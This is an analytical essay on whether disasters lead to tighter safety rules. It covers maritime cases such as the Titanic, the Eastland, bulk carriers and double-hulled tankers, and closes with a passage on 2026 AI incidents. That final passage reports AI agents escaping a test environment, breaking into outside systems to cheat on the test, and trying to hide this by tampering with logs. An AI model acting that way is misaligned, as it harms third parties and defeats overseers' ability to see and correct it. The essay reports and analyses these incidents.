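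Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, tested whether five events changed how individual politicians vote: Three Mile Island, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez, and the discovery of toxic waste beneath the Love Canal neighbourhood in New York State. Kahn collected 380 votes on environmental bills in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002, fifteen of them on bills tied to one of the events. The same members voted on both kinds of bill in the same year, so Kahn could compare each member's votes on disaster bills with their votes on other environmental bills.

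On average, members were about 5 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on the disaster bills than on other bills. Kahn thinks this is because the disaster bills were more ambitious. Their sponsors had taken the environmental side in 73 per cent of votes, compared with 57 per cent for the sponsors of other bills. If he is right, disasters affect the bills politicians propose more than they affect politicians' views.

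Kahn took the votes in the study from an environmental group's scorecard, which mostly leaves out bills that nearly everyone supports. The study can therefore miss broad agreement after a disaster, which may be the disaster's most important effect. After the Exxon Valdez spill, for example, the House passed an oil-spill bill by 375 votes to 5.

Knapp and Franses (2009), in *Does ratification matter and do major conventions improve safety and decrease pollution*, offer a partial count for shipping. They list 45 milestones in maritime regulation, adopted or started between 1966 and 2004, and note which disaster, if any, each one responded to. Here is the list, sorted by type.

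| Type of milestone | Number | Linked to a named disaster |
|---|---|---|
| IMO conventions, protocols and amendments | 28 | 12 |
| US and EU laws | 3 | 3 |
| Regional agreements on port state control | 7 | 1 |
| Other, such as labour conventions and industry inspections | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 17 |

Knapp and Franses write that IMO's legislation typically follows a major disaster, but fewer than half of the IMO milestones they list followed one. Laws that the United States and the European Union made on their own fit the claim better, though three cases are too few to prove much.

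The list has errors in both directions. It gives no disaster for the 1978 SOLAS protocol, although the conference that adopted it followed the Argo Merchant and other tanker accidents. It also gives none for the 1994 amendments that made the safety management code compulsory, a rule that goes back to the Herald of Free Enterprise disaster. But it links the 1974 SOLAS convention to the Titanic, which had sunk 62 years earlier, and MARPOL's rules on liquid chemicals to the Torrey Canyon, which was carrying crude oil. Correcting all four errors would leave the total at 12 of 28.

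These 28 are also only the changes that Knapp and Franses considered important. IMO adopts many smaller amendments that no disaster prompted, so the share prompted by disasters would probably be lower if every amendment were counted. But that count would give a new standard for door labels the same weight as a requirement for double hulls, and the claim about disasters is mainly about large changes.

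### Three disasters that IMO's rules missed or followed late

The deadliest peacetime shipping disaster on record did not lead to a new convention. On 20 December 1987 the Philippine ferry Doña Paz collided with the Vector, a small tanker carrying petrol and other fuels, and both ships burned. The ferry was licensed for about 1,500 passengers but carried far more, many of them not on the passenger list. Estimates of the death toll exceed 4,000, and about two dozen people survived.

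The Herald of Free Enterprise capsized nine months before the Doña Paz sank, with far fewer deaths, yet its loss changed the international rules. This is largely because SOLAS covers international voyages. The Herald was sailing from Belgium to England, while the Doña Paz was sailing between two Philippine ports.

The Doña Paz disaster also involved breaches of existing rules. Overcrowding was illegal, and investigators found that the Vector had no valid licence and no properly qualified master. The Philippines needed better enforcement more than new rules, but enforcement remained weak. Other ferries from the same company sank in 1988, 1998 and 2008, the last with about 800 deaths. IMO adopted model regulations for domestic ferries in 2022, but they are voluntary.

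The General Slocum was also on a domestic trip when it caught fire in New York's East River on 15 June 1904. Most of the passengers were women and children from a German Lutheran church. A federal inspector had passed the ship weeks before, but the fire hoses burst, the cork in the life jackets had rotted, and the crew had never held a proper fire drill.

In the United States, President Roosevelt responded to the disaster by appointing a commission and dismissing senior inspectors, and the trade magazine WorkBoat says the fire led to closer examination of emergency equipment. But a badly inspected excursion boat gave foreign governments little reason to change their own laws, and no international body on ship safety existed to propose changes.

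Bulk carriers, which carry loose cargo such as iron ore, coal and grain, did sail internationally, so SOLAS applied to them. They sank for years before IMO adopted special rules. A heavy cargo such as iron ore fills only a small part of the hold, leaving a large space for seawater. If the front hold floods, the weight can break the wall behind it, and the ship can sink within minutes.

The Derbyshire disappeared in a typhoon off Japan in September 1980 with all 44 people aboard. She was the largest British merchant ship ever lost. Nobody had seen her sink, and she had sent no distress call. The British government at first declined to hold a formal inquiry, but ordered one after a sister ship was wrecked off Ireland in 1986. The inquiry concluded in 1989 that the sea had probably overwhelmed the Derbyshire. Seafarers' unions paid for the expedition that finally found her wreck in 1994.

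More than 40 bulk carriers sank in 1990 and 1991, killing about 250 people. IMO responded first by requiring more thorough inspections of bulk carriers' hulls. In November 1997 it added a chapter to SOLAS that required many bulk carriers to be strong enough to stay afloat with a flooded hold, and in December 2002 it required alarms that warn the crew of water in the holds. The strength rule took effect in 1999 and the alarm rule in 2004, nineteen and twenty-four years after the Derbyshire sank.

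It is doubtful that the 1997 chapter's rules would have saved the Derbyshire. Psaraftis (2002), in *Maritime Safety*, finds it far from clear that they would have, and considers the master's decision to sail as he did in such weather more relevant. The final British inquiry, in 2000, cleared the crew and concluded that water had entered through the bow and that the waves had then broken the hatch covers. The chapter was therefore more a response to the general pattern of losses than to the ship's specific failure.

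### Why some disasters lead to rules

The number of deaths in a disaster is a poor guide to whether new rules follow. Psaraftis names the Exxon Valdez, the Erika, the Herald of Free Enterprise, the Scandinavian Star, the Estonia and the Derbyshire as disasters that drove maritime rules. The grounding of the Exxon Valdez killed nobody. Psaraftis does not mention the Doña Paz, which killed more people than all six combined.

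Who the victims were seems to matter more. Knapp and Franses link their 17 milestones to nine disasters, each of which killed mainly Europeans or North Americans or polluted their coasts. European and North American governments had the expertise and influence to push proposals through the IMO, and their ports were important enough for them to act alone. But the victims of the General Slocum were also Americans, so the country affected cannot be the whole explanation.

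The South Korean ferry Sewol, which sank in 2014 with about 300 deaths, also counts against a simple link between wealth and international rules. South Korea was rich and the coverage was intense, but the sinking did not lead to a major change in SOLAS. The country's president called for the coast guard to be disbanded, WorkBoat reported. The ferry was on a domestic route, and for ferries, whether the treaty covers the voyage explains the outcome at least as well as who was aboard.

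News coverage is probably necessary for a rapid response. Bulk carriers sank far from cameras, each with 20 or 30 people aboard, and no single loss held the public's attention for long. Coverage also fades quickly. Kahn found that New York Times articles about disasters dropped to zero within three years, about the average time between the adoption of a maritime rule and its entry into force. But coverage is not enough, since hurricanes get heavy coverage every few years and have rarely led to stronger state laws.

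Organised advocates can keep attention on an issue after the press has moved on. The families of the Derbyshire's crew campaigned for twenty years, and without them and the unions the cause of the sinking might never have become known. Their campaign also shows the limits of advocacy, because IMO acted only after dozens more ships had sunk. California's earthquake engineers had an easier task, since each new earthquake in the state gave them another chance to make their case.

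Much of the evidence also supports the need for a ready proposal. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), Congress had already settled most of its arguments over a new drug law, but the bill had stalled. It passed in 1938. For bulk carriers, no such proposal was ready, because nobody could offer a rule that would have saved the Derbyshire without knowing why it had sunk.

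Historians look for the origins of laws that passed, which makes it easier to find the proposals that were ready in those cases. Few people search for drafts that were available after a disaster but never became law. It is therefore hard to say how much a ready draft improves the odds of a new law, though lawmakers clearly have little to adopt after a disaster with no known remedy.

The cases suggest that a disaster is most likely to tighten the rules quickly when a government with power over the industry feels threatened and already has a proposal ready. Both conditions held after the Exxon Valdez spill. Neither held at the international level after the Doña Paz sank, and both developed only gradually in the case of the bulk carrier losses.

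### Rules that came before a disaster

The clearest example in Knapp and Franses's list is the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which IMO added to SOLAS in November 1988. It replaced Morse code with satellite links and automatic distress signals. No particular shipwreck prompted it. IMO added it mainly because better technology had become available. Still, it improved on a requirement to carry radio that governments had imposed after earlier shipwrecks.

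Three newer codes deal with hazards that were expected to grow. Ship classification societies often present this kind of rule-making as new. DNV's *A proactive approach for safety*, for example, contrasts it with IMO's older practice of issuing rules in response to incidents.

The Polar Code, which sets rules for ships in Arctic and Antarctic waters, took effect in 2017, before any cruise ship had sunk there with heavy loss of life. In 1989 the cruise ship Maxim Gorkiy hit ice near Svalbard with more than 900 people aboard, and in 2007 the Explorer sank off Antarctica after striking ice, but everyone survived both accidents. Germany had proposed polar rules in 1991, two years after the Exxon Valdez spill. The code was therefore a response to near misses and expected growth in traffic, and it took about 25 years to go from proposal to binding rule.

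The code also left gaps. According to DNV, IMO was still writing recommendations on life-saving equipment for the cold in 2019. One problem was that the extra clothing, water and survival gear could reduce the number of people a lifeboat holds. The code did not cover fishing vessels and yachts because most SOLAS rules did not apply to them.

The code for ships that run on natural gas was more anticipatory. Norway proposed international rules in 2004, when only a few such ships existed, and IMO adopted them in 2015. They cover risks such as gas leaking into the engine room. But regulators could draw on experience with tankers, which had carried liquefied gas since the 1960s and often burned some of it in their engines. The code also made it easier to use a fuel that SOLAS had generally banned on other ships. Shipowners who wanted cleaner fuel therefore had a reason to support the code, which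 is rarely true of a rule that only adds costs.

For autonomous ships, IMO began with guidelines for trials, which it completed in June 2019. According to DNV, their basic principle is that a trial must be at least as safe as operating a conventional ship. In 2025, IMO planned to adopt a voluntary code in 2026 and bring a compulsory one into force in 2032. This is the clearest attempt of the three to write rules before an industry exists. It is also the least tested, since a voluntary code does not force any owner to spend money.

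These examples show that rules can change without a disaster first, but not that IMO can impose an expensive rule on an established industry that way. The polar and gas codes mostly affected small or new markets, and the work on autonomous ships has so far been voluntary.

### Formal safety assessment

After the Herald of Free Enterprise capsized, some reformers wanted each ship to have its own safety case. Chantelauve's *Generic Ship, Specific Ship* describes a long history of resistance to this idea. The IMO instead developed Formal Safety Assessment (FSA), which regulators can use to decide on a rule for a whole class of ships.

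IMO agreed in 1998 to use the method on bulk carriers and approved guidelines for it in 2002. For a bulk carrier, the five steps might start with an accident such as a wave breaking a hatch cover and flooding the front hold. Analysts would estimate how often this happens and how many people it kills. They would then consider measures such as stronger hatch covers, water alarms or a second skin along the sides. After comparing the costs and benefits of each, they would advise the governments that decide.

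Analysts usually compare a measure's costs and benefits by calculating its cost per life saved. The gross figure is the cost of the measure divided by the number of deaths it should prevent. For the net figure, analysts first subtract any money the measure saves, for instance by preventing the loss of the ship. IMO studies have often used a limit of about $3 million per life, and analysts normally recommend measures that cost less.

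A hypothetical bulk carrier has a crew of 20 and a working life of 25 years. Each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that damage to its side will sink it and kill everyone aboard. The expected number of deaths over its life is 20 × 25 × 1/1,000 = 0.5. A double-sided hull would cost $1.5 million and halve the risk, which would prevent 0.25 deaths. The gross cost is therefore $1.5 million ÷ 0.25 = $6 million per life saved.

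If the ship and its cargo are worth $40 million, the double side also prevents an expected loss of 25 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 × $40 million = $500,000. The net cost falls to $1 million ÷ 0.25 = $4 million per life saved, which is still above the limit. A $50,000 water alarm that prevents 0.05 deaths by giving the crew time to escape would cost $1 million per life saved. Analysts would therefore recommend the alarm and reject the double side.

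If the true chance of sinking were 1 in 400, the double side would prevent 0.625 deaths, at a gross cost of $2.4 million per life and a net cost of only $400,000. Changing only the estimated accident rate would therefore reverse the recommendation.

Something similar happened with real bulk carriers. In 2002 IMO decided, partly on the basis of safety assessments, that large new ones should have double sides. Greece then submitted a study with a different conclusion, and in 2004 governments made double sides optional. IMO has since acknowledged the problem of inconsistent assessments of the same subject, and it can now appoint a group of experts to review a study before a committee relies on it.

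The method can also lead governments to loosen safety rules, which they rarely do. After the Estonia sank, governments agreed to require helicopter landing areas on large passenger ships. Norway and the cruise industry assessed the requirement and found that the cost per life saved would be far too high on ships other than ferries. IMO dropped the requirement for those ships before it took effect.

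Psaraftis, a Greek engineer, supports methods of this kind but thought in 2002 that they had had very little impact. FSA was difficult and slow, and regulators seldom used it when they wanted to act quickly. After a disaster, the press and the public push politicians to show that they are doing something, but establishing the precise cause may take years. Few FSA studies have been done since 2002, which suggests that this has not changed much.

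Psaraftis also argued that regulators focused too much on ship design. Most accidents involve human error, but most of the new rules tried to help ships survive accidents and did little to prevent them. He thought a ship built to withstand reckless handling might even encourage it. After the ferry Heraklion sank in 1966, Greece tried prevention by forbidding passenger ships to sail in bad weather. He credited the ban with virtually eliminating deaths from bad weather on Greek passenger ships, although the Express Samina sank in 2000, killing 81 people, in weather below the ban's limit.

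His broadest complaint was that regulators did not say what they were trying to achieve. With a target, such as cutting ship collisions by a factor of ten in five years, they could compare measures in advance and check the results afterwards. He added that policymakers who have little idea what two policies would cost or achieve can only choose between them arbitrarily. These are fair criticisms, though analysts with a target would still have to find out how dangerous a ship is to begin with.

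They need data for that. In its guidelines, IMO tells them to review reports of accidents, near misses and equipment failures, and to state how reliable the information is. The bulk carrier studies could draw on data from decades of sinkings, so even a method meant for use before disasters happen relied on earlier ones.

A new technology has no such record. Suppose 50 autonomous ships operate for two years, or 100 ship-years, without a fatal accident. If the chance of a fatal accident were 3 in 100 per ship each year, the fleet would still have about a 5 per cent chance of avoiding one. The clean record therefore cannot rule out a risk thirty times higher than the 1 in 1,000 in the example above. It would take about 3,000 accident-free ship-years to show with the same confidence that the risk is below 1 in 1,000.

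Analysts can partly make up for missing accident data by testing components, studying near misses and asking experts. They can also use data from similar technology, as regulators did when they drew on experience with gas tankers to write the code for gas-fuelled ships. Soltani (2009) notes in *Proactive Maritime Safety* that risk-based methods raise problems of uncertainty, reduced confidence and the role of experts in decisions. These problems are worst when the technology is unlike anything before it, because experts then have no accidents to check their estimates against.

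## Whether the new rules reduced harm

A safety rule written after a disaster is meant to make later ones rarer or less severe. Oil tankers are a good test case because ITOPF, a non-profit organisation that advises on spills at sea, has figures going back to 1970. Even with these figures, it is hard to credit any one rule, because liability, inspections, navigation and ship design all changed within a few years of each other.

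### Tanker spills since 1970

The table shows accidental spills of seven tonnes or more worldwide, excluding acts of war. The figures come from ITOPF's *Oil Tanker Spill Statistics 2025* (2026).

| Period | Spills per year | Spills over 700 tonnes per year | Oil lost in the whole period (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 78.8 | 24.5 | 3,195,000 |
| 1980s | 45.4 | 9.4 | 1,175,000 |
| 1990s | 35.8 | 7.7 | 1,134,000 |
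| 2000s | 18.1 | 3.2 | 196,000 |
| 2010s | 6.3 | 1.8 | 164,000 |
| 2020 to 2025 | 7.2 | 2.3 | 42,000 |

There were six such spills in 2025, and they released about 4,000 tonnes of oil. The annual number of spills has fallen by more than 90 per cent since the 1970s, even though the oil trade has grown, but it has barely changed since 2010.

Double hulls cannot explain the early part of the decline. The National Research Council reports that only 4 per cent of the world's tankers had them in 1990, and by then the yearly number of spills had long been falling. MARPOL is not a good explanation either, because spills over 700 tonnes dropped from 32 in 1979 to 4 in 1982, the year before the treaty took effect. Some owners had started building to its standards early, but the oil trade also shrank in the early 1980s, so there was less oil to spill.

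The causes of spills have changed too. Groundings accounted for 30 per cent of spills in the 1970s and 8 per cent since 2010. But ITOPF counts only spills, so its figures leave out groundings in which the inner hull held. The fall could therefore be due to better hulls, better navigation or both. The share of spills due to hull failure also fell sharply after the 1990s, which fits the scrapping of old ships and stricter surveys.

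Tonnage is a less reliable measure than the number of spills, because a single ship can account for most of the oil lost in a decade. The Sanchi, a double-hulled tanker, collided with a freighter off Shanghai in 2018, burned and sank with the loss of all 32 crew. Its second hull was little help against a fire of that size. The Sanchi lost 113,000 tonnes of very light oil, about 70 per cent of the total for the 2010s and three times as much as the Exxon Valdez.

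### Separating the hull from liability and inspection

In 1998, at Congress's request, the National Research Council published a review of the double-hull rule. Its committee found that no tanker or barge spilled more than a million gallons in American waters between 1991 and 1995, the first five-year period without such a spill since records began in 1973. There had been 18 from 1973 to the end of 1990, an average of one a year. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of five years without one would have been below 1 per cent, so the improvement was probably not luck.

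The double-hull rule came too late to be the explanation either, since its age limits began only in 1995 and the Coast Guard's rules for the remaining single-hulled ships came later. The committee credited several other changes. Owners had become more aware of what a spill could cost them, partly because OPA 90 had raised their liability. Port states inspected more ships, carrying out more than 40,000 inspections in 1994 across Europe, Canada, Australia, South America and the United States. Oil companies checked a tanker's condition and its owner's record before hiring it, and began to share their findings.

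The committee could not say how much each change contributed, or even prove that the ships calling at American ports had improved. But if its explanation is right, the Exxon Valdez disaster led to rules on money and conduct that reduced spills quickly because they applied to old ships as soon as they took effect.

To estimate what double hulls would add, the committee compared 36 designs of tankers and barges, some with one hull and some with two. Its analysts used a probabilistic method, which calculates how much oil would escape in many possible collisions and groundings and weights each kind of damage by its likelihood. They projected that replacing a single-hulled fleet with a double-hulled one would prevent four out of five spills from collisions and groundings, and reduce the oil lost in these accidents by two thirds. The reduction in oil lost is smaller because accidents that break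 through both hulls tend to be severe.

Collisions and groundings had caused about 70 per cent of the oil spilled from tankers and barges over the previous fifteen years. Preventing two thirds of that would cut the total by about 47 per cent, which is a large reduction but much smaller than readers might infer from "four out of five".

Yip, Talley and Jin (2011), in *The effectiveness of double hulls in reducing vessel-accident oil spillage*, analysed pollution incidents that the US Coast Guard had investigated from 2001 to 2008. They used a tobit regression, which suits quantities that cannot fall below zero. On average, a double hull reduced the size of the spill by 62 per cent in a tanker accident and 20 per cent in a barge accident.

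This is better evidence about the hull than the falling trend, because single-hulled and double-hulled ships were sailing in the same years, under the same liability law and inspectors. But it is not an experiment, and double-hulled ships were also newer, and their owners may have been more careful in ways that accident records do not show. The study also measures spill size, so it cannot show whether accidents became rarer.

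The weak result for barges matters because barges spilled more oil than tankers. From 1991 to 1995, barges accounted for about half of the oil spilled from vessels in American waters, and tankers for about a tenth. If those shares applied to accidents and stayed the same, reductions of 20 per cent for barges and 62 per cent for tankers would cut the total by about 16 per cent. That probably understates the benefit, because the rule was meant to prevent very large spills and no tanker had one in those years.

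### Whether the benefit was worth the cost

Brown and Savage (1996), in *The economics of double-hulled tankers*, compared the cost of the American requirement for double hulls with the damage from oil spills it would prevent. In their most probable scenario, the benefits were 20 per cent of the costs. They then assumed that double hulls would prevent every spill from collisions and groundings, and that each gallon would otherwise have done as much damage as a gallon from the Exxon Valdez. The benefits were still less than half of the costs, so the rule would be justified only if the Exxon Valdez damage were more than twice what they estimated.

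The National Research Council estimated that a double-hulled world fleet would cost about $30 billion more than a single-hulled one to build and run for 20 years. That comes to about 10 cents a barrel, or between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the delivered cost of oil, which customers would hardly notice. Even a small cost per barrel can exceed the benefit, however, and the committee did not try to show that double hulls were the cheapest way to protect the sea.

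The more liability and inspections reduced spills, the harder it became to justify the cost of double hulls, which took longer to introduce. The $30 billion comes to $1.5 billion a year. Tankers lost an average of about 113,000 tonnes of oil a year in the 1990s. If double hulls prevented 47 per cent of that, each tonne kept out of the sea would cost about $28,000. If liability and inspections had already reduced spills by four fifths, double hulls would keep only a fifth as much oil out of the sea for the same money, and each tonne would cost about $140,000. These figures are only rough, because they apply an American breakdown of causes to the whole world.

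An earlier study of 17 tanker designs rated the double hull more favorably. It found that no design was best in every accident but that the double hull was among the best values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC*. This does not contradict Brown and Savage, since the best value among several designs can still cost more than it saves.

Governments have shown little interest in reopening the question of whether tankers need double hulls. In August 2012 the US Maritime Administration announced a study of their safety, economic and environmental effects, noting that tankers were carrying thousands of extra tons of steel. It then cancelled the study "at the convenience of the Government", according to PortNews' *MARAD cancels study questioning double hull wisdom*. Tightened rules usually stay in place in this way. The ships already had second hulls, so officials had little to gain by reviewing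 the requirement.

### Lifeboats and the Eastland

A rule that guards against the last accident can make a different accident more likely. Some early double-hulled tankers could become unstable while loading because of their tank layout, and more than half of the smaller ones had that layout. In the best-known example, the passenger steamer Eastland rolled over beside a Chicago wharf on 24 July 1915, killing 844 people. Many writers blame the lifeboats added to the ship after the Titanic sank.

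Lochbaum writes in *What is the “Eastland Phenomena”?* that the Eastland "very likely would not have capsized" if the Titanic had not sunk, because new SOLAS laws had forced the Eastland's owners to add boats and rafts high on the ship. He names the wrong law, since the 1914 SOLAS convention was not being applied in the United States. The relevant American law was the Seamen's Act.

The Seamen's Act was not due to apply until November 1915, after the Eastland disaster, but the ship's owners had already added lifeboats because of an earlier change in inspections, according to *Remembering the Eastland* (Christensen, 2015). In April 1912, just after the Titanic sank, federal inspectors began to judge lifeboat space by the number of passengers, and the Eastland's limit dropped to 2,000 for the 1913 season. In early July 1915 the owners added three lifeboats and six rafts, and an inspector raised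 the limit to 2,500 passengers and 70 crew. The ship capsized three weeks later with a full load.

The Eastland was dangerous long before the Titanic sank in 1912. Its builders had changed the design after calculating its stability and never tested the result. In July 1904, it leaned so far to both sides on a trip from South Haven that it nearly capsized. Its ballast tanks had no gauges, so the engineers estimated how full they were from how long the pumps had been running. The historian George Hilton, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, wrote that people said the ship "behaved like a bicycle", steady under way and unstable when loading or unloading. Inspectors paid attention only to how it behaved under way.

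The new boats and rafts weighed 10 to 14 tons. That spring the owners had also laid 30 to 60 tons of concrete over rotting decks. The higher a weight sits, the more it reduces a ship's stability. If the boats sat three times as far above the ship's centre of gravity as the concrete did, 12 tons of boats would have had the same effect as 36 tons of concrete. So the boats could have made a real difference to a ship with so little stability to spare.

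The additional passengers, whom the owners had bought the boats to be able to carry, probably mattered more than the weight of the boats. At 65 kg each, 500 people weigh about 32 tonnes, more than twice as much as the boats, and they could all move to one side. The lifeboat rule therefore contributed to the disaster mainly by tying the number of passengers to the number of boat places, when nobody was checking how many people the ship could carry without capsizing.

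In December 1913 A. A. Schantz, an executive of a Great Lakes shipping company, warned a Senate committee that the proposed Seamen's Act would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one to capsize. His commercial interest in defeating the bill made the warning easy to dismiss. No law required a stability test, and the inspection service could not have carried one out. After the disaster, a district supervisor told the Secretary of Commerce that his staff could not calculate the stability of the ships they inspected.

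The Eastland disaster then led to more rules. Within two weeks the city of Chicago required stability tests for large lake steamers. To test the Christopher Columbus, officials loaded 7,500 sandbags of 100 pounds each and moved them all to one side. The ship leaned 12 degrees and passed. A 1917 law gave senior inspectors control over increases in passenger numbers. According to Christensen, all of the inquiry's recommendations eventually became law, though the one for federal approval of ship designs took many years.

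### What the Costa Concordia had in common with the Titanic

On the night of 13 January 2012, the captain of the cruise ship Costa Concordia took it close to the Italian island of Giglio to salute people ashore. The ship struck a rock, lost power and came to rest on its side near the harbour. Of the more than 4,200 people aboard, 32 died. The captain gave the order to abandon ship more than an hour after the impact.

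That year Schröder-Hinrichs, Hollnagel and Baldauf compared the grounding of the Costa Concordia with the loss of the Titanic. Psych Safety's *From Titanic to Costa Concordia* summarises their argument that the human and organisational factors were essentially the same after a century of new rules. In both cases the officers treated departing from the planned route as normal, and the ship's reputation for advanced technology made people overconfident.

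They criticized investigators as much as crews. They argued that such factors do harm in combination, and that most investigators put too much confidence in new technical rules. A rule about bulkheads, for example, doesn't prevent a company from tolerating detours. *The 'Titanic Syndrome'* (2012) came to a similar view of the evacuation. It attributes the delays in mustering and evacuating passengers to distraction on the bridge and normalcy bias, the tendency to assume things are still normal, and concludes that the disaster resulted from systemic failures as much as from human error.

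Overconfidence and small departures from plan are common on voyages that end safely, so an investigator who looks for them after a wreck will nearly always find them. To show that either causes accidents, a researcher would have to compare ships that sank with similar ships that did not, rather than compare two wrecks with each other.

About two thirds of the people on the Titanic died, compared with fewer than 1 per cent on the Costa Concordia. The rules don't account for all of this difference, because the Costa Concordia grounded within sight of a harbour in calm weather, while the Titanic sank in freezing water far from land. But the Costa Concordia had enough lifeboat places for everyone, and most people left in the boats, even though the ship's lean made some boats impossible to launch.

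Technical rules seem to have done more to limit the harm from mistakes than to stop people making them, and even limiting harm depends on the crew. The Conversation's *Another Titanic change is needed to save more lives at sea* (2014) reported that only two of the Sewol's lifeboats were launched when the ship capsized in 2014.

### Delays and the exemption of existing ships

The rules that followed the three best-known shipping disasters took 16 to 26 years to come into full effect. Most of that time passed after governments had agreed on the rules.

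| Accident | Full effect | Years to agree on a rule | Further years to full effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanic, 1912 | SOLAS convention in general force, 1933 | Under 2 | 19 | About 21 |
| Torrey Canyon, 1967 | MARPOL in force, 1983 | Over 6 | 10 | Over 16 |
| Exxon Valdez, 1989 | Last exceptions for tankers without double hulls end in US waters, 2015 | Under 2 | 24 | Almost 26 |

These totals overstate the delay, because each rule had some effect earlier. Shipowners added lifeboats within weeks of the Titanic's sinking, and new tankers for the American trade had double hulls from the early 1990s. War and slow ratification held up the two treaties, but Congress deliberately made the timetable after the Exxon Valdez spill slow by letting existing ships keep trading.

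Lawyers call this exemption grandfathering. It is common in construction rules because adding a second hull to an old ship means rebuilding most of it, while equipment such as a radio can be installed in days. A tanker often lasts about 25 years. If the ships in a fleet are evenly spread in age and owners replace them as they wear out, a rule for new ships covers only 4 per cent of the fleet after one year, 20 per cent after five, and half after more than twelve. Double-hulled ships spread more slowly than that at first, and made up 10 per cent of the world's tankers in 1994.

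The Coast Guard decided that no structural change to the remaining single-hulled ships was both technically and economically feasible, and required none. According to the National Research Council, owners did have to follow new rules on surveys, watchkeeping and the depth of water beneath the ship.

Exempting old ships also gives owners a reason to keep them. The National Research Council estimated that a double-hulled tanker cost 9 to 17 per cent more to build than a single-hulled one, and 5 to 13 per cent more to run and maintain. It expected some owners of very large single-hulled tankers to load less oil in certain tanks so that the ships could trade for 30 years instead of 25. A strict rule for new ships can therefore keep the ships that worried lawmakers in use for longer, unless it also sets a date for retiring them, as OPA 90 did for most tankers.

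There are good reasons for the exemption. Congress might never have passed a rule that forced thousands of tankers out of service at once, and owners who had ordered a legal ship could reasonably expect to use it. But people on old ships bear the risk in the meantime, as the passengers of the Yarmouth Castle did.

### What a ratchet needs in order to work

The record at sea shows that tightening rules after disasters can reduce harm. It did so under favourable conditions, four of which seem essential: losses were bounded, investigators could find the causes, accidents resembled one another, and there was enough time.

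Tightening rules after disasters works only if the losses are small compared with what survives. The world had about 3,000 single-hulled tankers in the late 1990s, and when one was wrecked, the rest of the fleet, the shipyards and the governments were still able to carry out a new rule. Each disaster was terrible for the people it struck, but the industry and society could recover and try again.

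Investigators need wreckage, witnesses or records. Maitland writes in *Lessons of the Titanic 1912-2012, Part 4* that governments have had a treaty duty to investigate casualties to their own ships since the 1948 SOLAS convention, but he describes progress since then as slow and sometimes frustrating. For lack of evidence, the cause of the Derbyshire's loss stayed in dispute for twenty years. Poor records also kept the National Research Council's committee from testing whether older ships spilled more oil, because the Coast Guard's spill database identified the ship in only about 10 per cent of major casualties.

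For such rules to work, future accidents also have to resemble past ones. Tankers run aground and collide in much the same way year after year, and ITOPF has records of more than 10,000 spills, most of them small. Engineers could use such accidents to estimate what a second hull would do. But lawmakers had learned from a liner that sank slowly in mid-ocean, and they applied the lesson to the Eastland, a lake steamer whose main danger was rolling over.

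Safety rules take time to write and apply, which is easy to overlook with ships because they change slowly. A tanker built in 2015 was similar enough to one built in 1990 for the same rule to make sense for both, so a 25-year timetable could still work. From 1990 to 2014, while governments were phasing out single hulls, tankers worldwide still spilled about 1.36 million tonnes of oil, roughly 37 times as much as the Exxon Valdez. Coasts and fisheries could absorb that damage while the fleet was being replaced. If a danger grows faster than governments can write and apply a rule, the next accident may be worse than the one the rule was meant to prevent.

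## What the AI incidents of 2026 did to AI rules

AI agents are programs that use an AI model to carry out long tasks with little human help. In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack drew a lot of attention but did little known damage. It is a first test of whether AI rules tighten after accidents, as shipping rules have.

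### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI deliberately left some safeguards off while testing how well its models could hack. The agents in the test ran on two OpenAI models, one an unreleased prototype. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the agents escaped the closed test environment and got into several outside systems. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking for information that would let them cheat on the test.

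Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Painter said roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating, partly by attempting to interfere with logs, as Liu (2026) reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

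The known damage was small. Besides Hugging Face, the agents compromised a customer of another technology company, Modal. According to the broadcaster KQED, it was still unclear in late July whether they had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. None of these accounts mentions an injury. The attack was therefore both an accident with limited losses and a near miss for something worse.

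Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July. On 30 July Anthropic, a rival developer, disclosed that its own models had hacked three companies during tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says companies reported further cases in September, some involving government websites.

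After a major shipwreck, a government usually appoints investigators. In this case, the public learned the details from OpenAI itself and a group of outside investigators, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In September, Senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry and sent OpenAI 16 questions, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to testify at the hearing.

### Responses up to December 2026

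The table lists the main American responses and whether each one is binding.

| Date | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Secure AI Development Act (Senate): tests before release and a voluntary system for reporting incidents | Proposed |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act (House): the government could order a company to shut down a model | Proposed |
| 23 July | FRONTIER Act (House): safety plans, outside audits and incident reports | Proposed |
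| 4 September | Three state legislators ask AI companies for an industry safety pact | Voluntary |
| 9 September | California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent safety assessments and auditors | Binding |
| 16 September | Ten House members ask their leaders to act on "warning shots" | Request for legislation |
| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Voluntary |
| September | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (both houses) | Proposed |
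| 29 September | Six technology executives sign a safety accord with President Trump | Voluntary |
| 30 September | Senate hearing on "rogue AI" | No rule |
| 19 November | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed |

Congress had passed no binding law on AI safety by early December. Several bills were in circulation, but there was no consensus on which ideas could become law, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Tam, a lawyer, wrote in a late November survey of the field in *United States* that the federal proposals had not been enacted.

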